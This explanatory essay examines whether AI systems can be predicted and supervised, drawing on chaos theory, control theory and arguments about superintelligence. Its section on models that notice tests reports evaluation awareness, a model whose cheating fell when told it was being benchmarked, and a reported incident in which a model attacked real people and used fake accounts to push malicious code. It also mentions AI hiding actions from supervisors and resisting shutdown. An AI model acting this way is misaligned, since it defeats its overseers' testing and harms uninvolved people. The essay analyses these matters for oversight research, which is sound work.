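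Israeli and Goldenfeld found a description in blocks for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. Some of the blocks follow rules as complicated as the original ones, so such a description doesn't always make an automaton easy to predict. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they did not know whether they had lacked computing power or no such description exists. They consider rule 110 irreducible because it can carry out any computation, which is a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. One simple description they found for rule 110 shows only that the pattern □■□■□ can occur in the first row but never afterwards.

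Israeli and Goldenfeld call this prediction trivial, and as physics it is, but it would be all a gatekeeper needed if the pattern □■□■□ opened a safe. Checking the prediction takes only minutes, because five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells in the row above, and those seven have only 128 possible combinations.

A rough forecast is good enough for safety only when the harm would show up in it. An engineer who wants to keep a tank from bursting needs to predict the pressure, but not the motion of individual molecules. A bank that can predict its AI's total payments to within 1% may still miss the one payment that goes to a thief. The bank needs a prediction about individual payments, such as that none will ever go to an account the customer hasn't approved.

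### Running a copy first

If there is no shortcut for predicting what a system will do, people can still run a copy in isolation and start the original only if the copy does no harm. If the system is a calculation that needs nothing from outside, a copy with the same starting data and random numbers will do exactly what the original would do. Its owner can then check and use the copy's result without running the original.

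However, the copy takes time to run. If the program is irreducible and runs for a day, the copy takes a day on an equally fast computer. If the program never stops, the copy shows only what happens until someone stops watching.

Most AI systems also respond to the outside world, so the copy needs the same inputs as the original. To find out what a shop's AI will do tomorrow, the copy would need the messages that customers will send tomorrow. Yesterday's messages make a good test until the copy does something the original didn't. If it offers a refund that the shop refused yesterday, there is no record of how the customer would have replied, so somebody has to simulate the customer. Longer tests require simulating more of the world, and Wolfram would add that the world may be irreducible too.

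The shop can avoid this by holding each message the AI writes until a checker approves it. The AI then works with real customers and real inputs, as it does behind McCann's gate. But the checker still needs a model of the customer to judge what the customer will do after reading a message, and no such model will be exact. An inexact model may be good enough if small differences stay small, but in a chaotic system they grow.

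### The forecast horizon

Suppose x is the number of fish in a pond, as a share of the most the pond can hold. In a simple model, next year's share is 4x(1 − x), so a few fish multiply quickly and too many fish starve. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays at 0.75. If x is 0.751, its distance from 0.75 roughly doubles every year. It reaches 0.949 after eight years and falls to 0.194 after nine, while a keeper who measured 0.75 at the start still expects 0.75.

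In a chaotic system, a small error grows on average by a factor of e^(λt) over a time t, where the number λ measures how fast neighbouring paths separate. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest error that people can tolerate. This gives the forecast horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

For the pond, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year, because errors double every year on average. If the keeper can tolerate an error of 0.2, the formula gives these horizons:

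| Error in the first count | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.6 years |
| 0.000001 | 17.6 years |
| 0.000000001 | 27.6 years |

Each thousandfold gain in precision adds the same ten years. In weather models where errors double about once a day, it adds ten days.

Chaos is a different obstacle from irreducibility. This pond has a shortcut: if x is the starting share, the share after n years is sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x), so a pocket calculator can work out any year directly. The forecast still fails because the factor 2ⁿ also multiplies the error in the first count. A faster computer does not help because it cannot make that count more accurate.

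### Weather beyond two weeks

According to the formula, ever better measurements would push the horizon back without limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements of the atmosphere can extend a forecast only so far, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones. Better instruments remove the errors at one scale, but errors at smaller scales remain and spread to larger scales more quickly. Suppose that making the measurements twice as fine adds four days to the forecast, doing so again adds two, and the next time adds one. If the gains keep halving, their total never reaches eight days. If Lorenz is right, the horizon is a limit of principle for anyone with imperfect measurements.

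Meteorologists usually put the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 study of an early weather model in which errors doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged. In more detailed models, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

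Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran a forecast from the recorded weather of a day in 2020, compared it with what happened, and adjusted the starting data slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather data, yet the error after ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts showed some skill for 33 days and stayed useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days.

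Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting data required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim say that the starting data exist but leave open whether anyone could find them in advance.

The adjustments also seem to correct some of GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting data to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference.

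A more serious doubt is whether such models reproduce the process on which Lorenz's argument depends. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that errors spread to larger scales as they should, but that the models reproduce poorly the rapid early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim found the same gap in GraphCast. When they started it from nearly identical data, the differences shrank at first and only then began to double about once a day. They reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere and not just another run of the model, so errors in small swirls may have little effect on large weather patterns.

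The experiment might instead show how easily people can steer GraphCast, rather than how far ahead they could predict the atmosphere. In a chaotic model, a tiny change at the start makes an enormous difference a month later, so someone who knows how the weather turned out can look for the change that leads to it. The evidence against this explanation is that the adjusted forecasts had to match the weather at every six-hour step, and the starting data contain only 1.6% as many numbers as the weather they had to reproduce. The experiment weakens the case for a two-week limit but does not refute it.

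### Steering with small corrections

The sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to forecast also means that small pushes have large effects. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed changes to a single adjustable quantity can hold a chaotic system in a regular, repeating motion. The method works from measurements alone, without the system's equations. In the same year, physicists used it to switch a real chaotic system between two motions at will.

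Suppose the keeper of the fish pond can change the growth factor, normally 4, by feeding the fish slightly more or less, and wants to hold the share at 0.75. For every 0.001 the share is above 0.75, the keeper raises the factor by 0.0107 for one year, and for every 0.001 below, the keeper lowers it by the same amount. If the share is 0.751, the factor becomes 4.0107 and next year's share is 0.74999. Without the correction, next year's share would be 0.748, and its distance from 0.75 would keep doubling.

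A counting error of 0.001 then makes next year's share wrong by about 0.002. But the keeper counts and corrects again each year, so the errors don't build up. The keeper can therefore hold the pond near 0.75 for a century, even though nobody could use such counts to forecast it ten years ahead if it were left alone.

The method works only if the system can already follow the chosen path by itself, even if the slightest disturbance would throw it off. Small corrections can hold the pond at 0.75 but not at 0.6, because a pond at 0.6 goes to 0.96 the next year. Holding it at 0.6 would require lowering the growth factor to 2.5, a change large enough to make it a different system.

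The keeper also has to wait until the pond comes close to 0.75. If the largest possible change to the factor is 0.1, this takes about 70 years on average, and if it is 0.01, about 700. An electronic circuit that goes through a thousand cycles a second would complete 700 cycles in less than a second. Ott and colleagues name this waiting time and the effect of noise as important issues. If a random disturbance is too large for the permitted corrections, the system moves away from the target value and the wait begins again.

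Corrections must also arrive in time. If the keeper receives each count a year late, a counting error of 0.001 causes a deviation of about 0.004 instead of 0.002, and every further year of delay doubles it. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with systems that change at least as fast as people can measure and correct them. Their method calculates each correction one or more cycles ahead. Control therefore requires some prediction, but only far enough ahead to cover the delay between measuring and acting.

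The original method does not apply directly to Hamiltonian systems, which lose no energy to friction, but *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* extends it to them.

People who supervise an AI on a long task can likewise check and correct it step by step without predicting the whole task. They need a safe course that the AI is able to follow, a way to notice when it leaves that course, and a correction that takes effect before the damage is done. The keeper can make up for a bad year by feeding the fish differently the next year, but if an AI sends a payment to a thief who then withdraws it, nobody can recall the money. An AI may also hide what it is doing or change its behavior to defeat its supervisors' plan, whereas the fish don't hide from the count or change how they breed to defeat the keeper's.

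## Can people predict a system that is smarter than they are or that reacts to the prediction?

A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, even though chess is not chaotic and both players see the whole board. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought people would be similarly unable to predict any mind far smarter than their own. In the 1960s he proposed a story about the first person with greatly increased intelligence, and the magazine editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

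Eliezer Yudkowsky turned Vinge's idea into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Someone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could make the same moves and play just as well. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves.

Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2020) argues by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

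The proof applies to people without tools. A beginner with an exact copy of a chess program can run it to foresee every move, provided the program makes no random choices. The beginner can then play as well as the program, as the argument says, but hasn't become any cleverer. People who first ran a copy of a superintelligence could likewise foresee its actions and match its performance without becoming cleverer themselves.

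The proof also rules out only predicting every decision. Suppose a good amateur correctly guesses nine out of ten of a grandmaster's moves. If the guesses succeed independently, the amateur has about a 1.5% chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game, but is still usually right about the next one. Even a beginner can predict moves that are obviously forced. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can predict better than chance.

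Faster computers do not remove this limit if the AI gets them too, because the limit depends on the difference between the two sides. But a supervisor seldom needs to predict every move the AI will make.

### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

Yudkowsky also gave the standard reply to the argument. When a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city, he can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will get there. Similarly, a spectator who has no idea how a grandmaster will beat a beginner can be almost certain that the grandmaster will win. As a player gets stronger, the result becomes easier to predict even though the moves become harder to predict.

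This confidence comes from the belief that the grandmaster chooses moves in order to win, not from the forecast of the moves. If the spectator thinks three moves are equally likely, a player who chose among them by rolling a die would fit the forecast perfectly but play much worse than the grandmaster. If the grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose, the spectator will be wrong, and the grandmaster's skill will make the loss more certain.

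A capable AI can usually bring about several outcomes, and its goal determines which one it brings about. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the goal. Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability allows for the reply, since it refers to specific actions and applies "even if we know" the system's final goals. But people are often still trying to find out what an AI's goal is.

People can predict some outcomes without knowing a system's goal. A chess bishop stays on squares of one colour whether its player wants to win or lose, as long as somebody enforces the rules. An AI with no connection to a safe will not open it. Other predictions need only a rough idea of the goal. A driver will stop for petrol on the way to almost any distant city, and an AI with almost any long task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. This is only a tendency, since designers might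 build an AI that puts shutdown orders ahead of its task.

A correct forecast of the outcome may also leave out what matters for safety. The friend may reach the airport as predicted but run a red light on the way. To rule that out, the passenger has to know that the friend cares about more than arriving, or that something will stop the car at a red light.

### An agent that does the opposite

A system is harder to predict if it can learn of the prediction. Imagine a lamp with a keyboard, wired to go dark when somebody types "on" and light up when somebody types "off". Nobody can type a correct prediction, even though the lamp is simple and everyone knows how it works. People can still know what the lamp will do, since someone who types "on" can be certain that it will go dark.

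In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that keeping a prediction secret would not always help. He imagined an agent who wants to do the opposite of whatever a predictor expects. The predictor knows everything relevant about the agent and does not reveal the prediction. But if the agent has the same information, the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation, learn the prediction and do the opposite. Contrary defeats its checker in the same way, except that Scriven's agent is a person.

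David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed the predictor and the agent could both finish their calculations. To predict what the agent will do, the predictor has to work through the agent's calculation, and the agent has to repeat everything the predictor does. Suppose each needs one step more than the other uses. If the agent uses 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001. To repeat those, the agent needs 1,002, so the predictor needs 1,003, and so on, which means they can't both have enough steps to finish.

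Either the predictor or the agent might succeed against an opponent with less time, but they cannot both succeed in the same contest. If the predictor has more computing power, the agent can't finish imitating the predictor and has to act without knowing the prediction. The reply therefore makes Scriven's limit a matter of resources rather than principle, at least for secret predictions. Reserving the fastest computers for the supervisor thus also helps in predicting an uncooperative AI, as long as the prediction stays secret.

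### Two machines that predict each other

In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a related limit that holds regardless of computing time. He defined an inference device as anything that somebody can set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the world. The definition covers computers, measuring instruments and human forecasters, and does not depend on any particular laws of physics.

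If people can set up two such devices independently, each with a display that shows "yes" or "no", the devices cannot both correctly answer every question about what the other will show. This holds even if they have unlimited computing power and neither sees the other's answer. Suppose one person asks device A, "Will B show yes?" and another asks device B, "Will A show no?" If A is right, it shows "yes" exactly when B does. If B is right, it shows "yes" exactly when A shows "no". If both were right, A would show "yes" exactly when it shows "no", which is impossible, so at least one of them is wrong.

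This is strictly a limit of principle, but a narrow one. Under the theorem, A can answer every question about B's display as long as B cannot do the same for A. Both can also be right about most questions that don't form such a loop. The proof requires the two setups to be independent, so it fails if setting up one device restricts what someone can ask the other.

The theorem means that people and an AI cannot both predict each other perfectly, but it doesn't determine which side has to fail. A bank can toss a coin to decide whether to inspect each payment its AI makes. This makes the inspections hard for the AI to predict, however clever it is, and the bank doesn't have to become any cleverer. It works only if the AI cannot see the result of the toss before it makes the payment.

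### When a public forecast comes true

Economists met the same problem because people change their plans in response to economic forecasts. If a forecast of high wheat prices makes farmers plant more wheat, prices fall and the forecast is wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can often account for the reaction and publish a forecast that comes true.

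Suppose a radio station forecasts the share p of drivers who will take a bridge instead of a tunnel. Drivers want to avoid traffic, so the share who actually take the bridge is 0.8 − 0.5p. If the station announces that nobody will take it, 80% do. If it announces that everybody will, 30% do. The station needs a forecast that equals its own result:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p

This gives 1.5p = 0.8, so p is about 0.533. If the station announces that 53.3% of the drivers will take the bridge, then 53.3% do, so the forecast is correct even though all the drivers heard it and reacted to it.

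The station can find this number without knowing the formula. If it announces 80% on Monday, 40% take the bridge. If it announces each day's result as the next day's forecast, the following results are 60%, 50%, 55% and 52.5%. The distance from 53.3% halves every day. This method can fail when the reaction is stronger. If the share is 1 − p, a forecast of 80% leads to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads back to 80%. A forecast of 50% would be correct, but the station will never reach it by repeating the last result.

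In general, a correct forecast exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast causes only a tiny change in the result. The result can't be below a forecast of p = 0 or above a forecast of p = 1, so it must equal the forecast at some p from 0 to 1. Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to extend this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

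This result doesn't apply to Scriven's agent because the agent's reaction to the forecast jumps. Suppose the agent acts if the announced chance of acting is below 50% and does nothing otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, because the agent is certain to act if the forecast is below 50% and certain not to if it is 50% or higher. If the agent instead tossed a fair coin to decide when the forecast was exactly 50%, that forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't help much in predicting whether the agent will act.

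The counter-result is more reassuring about drivers than about AI. Large groups of people tend to react smoothly to a forecast because different people change their minds at different points. A single AI deciding whether to make one large payment may instead switch abruptly. A thousand AI agents may also switch abruptly, because copies of the same model may all change their behaviour at the same forecast.

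### Models that notice tests

AI developers predict how a model will behave in use mainly by testing it before release. If the model recognises the test, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Evidence that models do this has grown quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties people rely on to monitor AI are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs of one AISI test whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

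The 96% is how often the model considered the possibility, not how often this changed what it did. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to this with an automated audit, which cheema describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and connected recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the recognition made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

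Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous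 version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

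The two findings are more consistent than they seem. The line peralice added mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it also hinted at the test's purpose. In both experiments, a model's idea of what the testers wanted to see may have mattered more than the fact of being tested.

Models also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software they relied on. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked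 in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so its belief about the test explains only part of what it did.

Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the tests. The test results alone cannot settle this, because we would expect the models to behave well in either case.

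### A flaw in the tests or a paradox?

Most of this is a flaw in the tests, and testers can reduce it by making tests look more like real use. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of test cases and real cases, and the best possible detector can sort 55% of them correctly. A model's rate of misbehaviour can then differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two. If the difference were larger, guessing "real" whenever the model misbehaved and "test" whenever it didn't would sort more than 55% of the cases correctly. If no detector can beat random guessing, the model must behave the same way in both settings, whatever its goals are.

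Current tests are far from this standard. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source program for alignment tests, to simulate realistic working environments. Yet AISI reports that all the models in one of its studies could reliably tell its test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. Another remedy is to examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems, wants outside evaluators to have the access needed to do this. They could then detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, and alter its internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes.

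Very rare behaviour is harder to deal with. If a model would do something disastrous once in a million real cases and never in a test, the two rates differ by only 0.0001 percentage points. A model that could tell tests from real use only slightly better than chance could produce that difference. Testers also can't copy some real situations safely. They can invent a billion-dollar bank account, but if they give the AI access to a real one, the test is no longer harmless. The July incident happened because a test was connected to the real world.

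These experiments differ from Scriven's kind of self-reference, in which the subject learns a prediction and does the opposite. Fable 5.2 seems to have done roughly what it thought the testers wanted, so a prediction of good behaviour would come true in the test and perhaps nowhere else. The parallel would be closer if developers published their tests and results, and later models learned from them how testers reach their conclusions. An AI trying to mislead the testers could then use that knowledge. Lewis and Richardson's reply would still apply, because the developers could keep new tests secret and use more computing power to design them than the AI has to recognise them.

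### Do AIs face the same limit?

Vinge's argument also applies to an AI that builds a smarter successor. If the AI could foresee everything the successor would decide, it would gain little except speed from building one. It therefore has to approve the successor without knowing what the successor will do. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces its own control problem.

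Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined a precise version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Like Deep Thought 1.0 in Haider's example, their AI acts only on proof. Löb's theorem therefore prevents it from approving a successor with the same axioms on the general ground that whatever the successor proves is true. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because its own axioms can include the claim that whatever the weaker ones prove is true. That successor can in turn approve only one with still weaker axioms. If the designers start from basic arithmetic and add such a claim a hundred times, the AI can have only a hundred generations of successors. Each generation must have weaker axioms than the one before, even though the purpose was to build a smarter system.

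No amount of computing power removes the obstacle, because a faster computer still reasons from the same axioms. But an AI could prove something more specific about its successor, or settle for high confidence instead of proof, as people do when they trust a mathematician.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, showed how this confidence might work in mathematics. The paper describes an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises these probabilities as it calculates. It sets them like market prices, so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the algorithm comes to rely on its own later probabilities. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 90%. It doesn't need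 a proof that its later probabilities will be right, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

This only partly solves the problem. The guarantee holds in the long run, with no date by which the trust becomes reliable, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also covers only beliefs about mathematics, so an AI could trust its successor's calculations completely and still not know whether the successor has the same goal.

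In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, frmsaul (2026) discusses the hope that clever AIs will realise how hard alignment is and slow down research, or refuse to build successors at all. The essay accepts that this could happen but argues that it won't necessarily. One reason is that machines' values may be "wider" than people's. People are comfortable only within a narrow range of temperatures, while robots can work in a much wider one. Similarly, people may find a future terrible if it lacks just one thing they care about, while an AI might be satisfied with a successor whose goals only roughly match its own.

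Nobody knows whether AIs will have such values. Some may also avoid the problem by copying themselves and running the copies faster, which would make them more capable without a new design. Both possibilities are consistent with Löb's theorem and Vinge's argument, because the AI would need less certainty, or less change, than people need when they build a mind unlike their own. This would not reassure people, since a successor similar enough to satisfy the AI that built it could still be far too different for people to live with.

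## How much information and speed does a controller need?

People can control some systems they cannot predict, such as the fish pond, if they can detect and correct each deviation in time. Mathematicians have worked out minimum requirements for this kind of control, and some critics of AI development conclude that people cannot meet them for a system much faster than themselves.

### A response for every disturbance

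In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different disturbances that can occur, or of different responses a controller can make. Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a room at 20 degrees. The table gives the room's temperature for each kind of weather and heater setting.

| Weather | Off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
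| Mild | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Cool | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Cold | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Frosty | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

With all four settings, the caretaker can keep the room at 20 degrees in any weather. If the heater has only "off" and "medium", the best the caretaker can do is 20 degrees on mild and cold days and 17 on cool and frosty ones. The four temperatures in each column are all different, so each setting produces a given temperature in at most one kind of weather. Two settings can therefore produce it in at most two of the four kinds, and the room will have at least two different temperatures across them.

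*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the law in logarithms:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and results, measured in bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and two bits distinguish four. Four kinds of weather and two heater settings give 2 − 1 = 1 bit of variety in the results, or two room temperatures. K stands for passive protection. If the caretaker insulates the room so well that mild days have the same effect indoors as cool ones, and cold days the same effect as frosty ones, K is one bit and a heater with two suitable settings is enough to keep the room at one temperature.

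In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected the law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. Similarly, a controller cannot remove more disturbance than it can carry information about.

A controller also has to respond often enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year and a guard who passes a door every three minutes, leaving an intruder two and a half minutes to break in. A company that can easily answer one request for information may miss its legal deadlines if a thousand arrive at once.

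The law of requisite variety applies only where different disturbances need different responses. A roof, for example, keeps out rain, snow and hail with a single response. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as a fact about the world may overlook effective controllers. Anyone who uses it to argue that an AI has too much variety for its supervisors must first show that supervision requires different responses to the AI's different behaviours.

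### Does a controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) seem to require more of a controller in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title is right, people can control an AI only if they have a model of it, and nobody has a good model of a large neural network.

Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by how low it keeps the entropy of the outcome, which is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove only that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

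Suppose the caretaker sometimes chooses "off" and sometimes "low" in the same weather, and the two settings give different temperatures. The caretaker could then make the temperature less varied by always choosing the setting that gives the more common of the two temperatures, so the original habit was not the best. If the two settings give the same temperature, the caretaker can drop one without loss. This leaves a list with one response for each kind of weather.

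By a model, Conant and Ashby mean only a list of the regulator's response to each state of the system. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, objects that their claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's parts and structure. A list that gives the same response to every state also counts, so even a roof qualifies. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complicated. They measure success by how little the outcome varies, not by whether it is good, so a heater that always keeps the room at 40 degrees gets the best possible score, an entropy of zero.

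The theorem therefore requires supervisors to tell apart the situations that need different responses, but not to understand how an AI works. A bank can block every payment to an unapproved account by comparing two account numbers, without knowing why its AI tried to make it.

Conant and Ashby also distinguish controllers that react to an error from those that react to its cause. A cow's brain makes the body produce more heat if the blood cools, but in an icy wind the skin senses the cold and the body responds before the blood has cooled. A controller that waits for the error, such as a bank that looks for stolen money in its monthly accounts, can never remove the error completely.

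### What feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out exactly how much a controller can gain by observing a system. Suppose a lamp in a locked room is equally likely to be on or off, and someone outside has a button that switches it to the other state. Pressing the button blindly leaves the chances at fifty-fifty. Someone who first learns whether the lamp is on, which is one bit of information, can make sure that it ends up off. In general,

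ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

For each bit of information a controller gathers about a system, it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what is possible without feedback. In symbols, ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C), where ΔH_closed is the reduction in uncertainty with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it, and I(X;C) is the information gathered. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller calculates its response, so a faster computer cannot raise the limit.

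If the button turns the lamp off instead of switching its state, the person outside doesn't need to know whether the lamp is on. ΔH_open is then already one bit. Touchette and Lloyd explain that the need for information comes from the kind of action available, because a switch that only swaps the states preserves the uncertainty. An emergency stop works like the "off" button, since a person can use it without knowing which of a million things the machine is doing.

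But removing uncertainty is only a precondition for control. Leaving the lamp permanently on removes as much uncertainty as leaving it permanently off, whichever state the controller wants. The bound also covers only the information a controller needs, not the work of figuring out which action is right.

### Holding an unstable system

The data-rate theorem answers a similar question for systems that run away from their target if left alone. Suppose a drone's distance from its course, in metres, follows the rule

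x(t+1) = 4x(t) + u(t)

Here x(t) is the distance at step t and u(t) is the correction. Without corrections, the distance quadruples at every step. A sensor measures the distance exactly but can send the controller only a short message at each step.

At first the controller knows only that x is somewhere in a range one metre wide. A two-bit message can indicate which quarter of the range x is in, so the uncertainty falls to 0.25 metres. By the next step it has grown back to one metre, so two bits exactly offset the growth. The correction keeps this range centred on the course. With one bit, the uncertainty falls only to half a metre and then grows to two metres, so it doubles at every step.

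Real drones also meet gusts of wind. If the wind adds 0.1 metres of uncertainty at each step, two bits are no longer enough:

| Message per step | Range after ten steps without wind | Range after ten steps with wind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1,024 m | 1,126 m |
| 2 bits | 1 m | 2 m, and still growing |
| 3 bits | 0.001 m | 0.2 m, and no longer growing |

The controller therefore needs more than two bits per step. The general rule, which *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews, is that the number of bits per step, R, must satisfy

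R > Σ log₂|λ|

Each λ is the factor by which a deviation in one direction grows at each step. The sum includes only the unstable directions, where |λ| is greater than 1. Deviations that shrink by themselves add nothing, as *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) confirms. If sideways deviations grow fourfold at each step and vertical ones eightfold, the controller needs more than 2 + 3 = 5 bits per step.

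The messages must also be reliable. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over a noisy link, every unstable direction needs its own reliable stream of messages. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) extends the requirement to the sensor. If the sensor's measurements carry too little information about the unstable directions, no method of calculating corrections can stabilize the system.

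Delay lets errors grow here, as it did in the fish pond, and extra bits don't help. Even if the controller always acts on a perfect measurement, when that measurement is five steps old the wind's 0.1 metres of uncertainty grows to about 137 metres.

For a given drone, sensor and link, this is a limit of principle, because computing power cannot replace missing information. But engineers can often install a better sensor, shorten the delay or build a drone that drifts more slowly.

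### A person supervising an AI

In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that people could lose effective control of their machines just by reacting too slowly, like a driver who sees a wall but hits it before the brakes take effect. His better-known advice, to be sure of the purpose put into a machine, was meant for machines whose actions are so fast and irrevocable that nobody can intervene before they are complete.

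*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey in which Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how much information people handle per second. They found a rate of about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing, movement and memory. They counted only information that changes the outcome, such as which key a typist presses, and not how hard. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the preceding text makes most letters easy to guess, so the total is about 10 bits a second. A brain implant might not help much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through one may eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

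An AI agent that writes 400 characters a second, a plausible speed for a current model, produces about 400 bits a second at one bit per character, which is about the output of 40 fast typists. A supervisor who reads four words a second could read only about a twentieth of what the agent writes, so reading everything from a thousand such agents would take about 20,000 people.

If errors quadrupled at every step, as the drone's do, a person who supplied 10 bits a second could keep the system under control only if it took fewer than five steps a second. At 50 steps a second, control would require more than ten such people, even if they divided the work perfectly. This example illustrates the problem, but it can't be used to calculate how many supervisors an AI needs, because nobody has measured such a growth factor for an AI agent and the simple formula is for linear systems.

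The figure of 10 bits a second can also overstate how fast a person can supervise. A yes-or-no verdict takes at most one bit, so by this count one person could approve ten refunds a second, but nobody could read the cases that quickly, as responsible approval requires. Supervisors are therefore likely to run out of time to understand the cases long before they reach the limit on how fast they can send verdicts.

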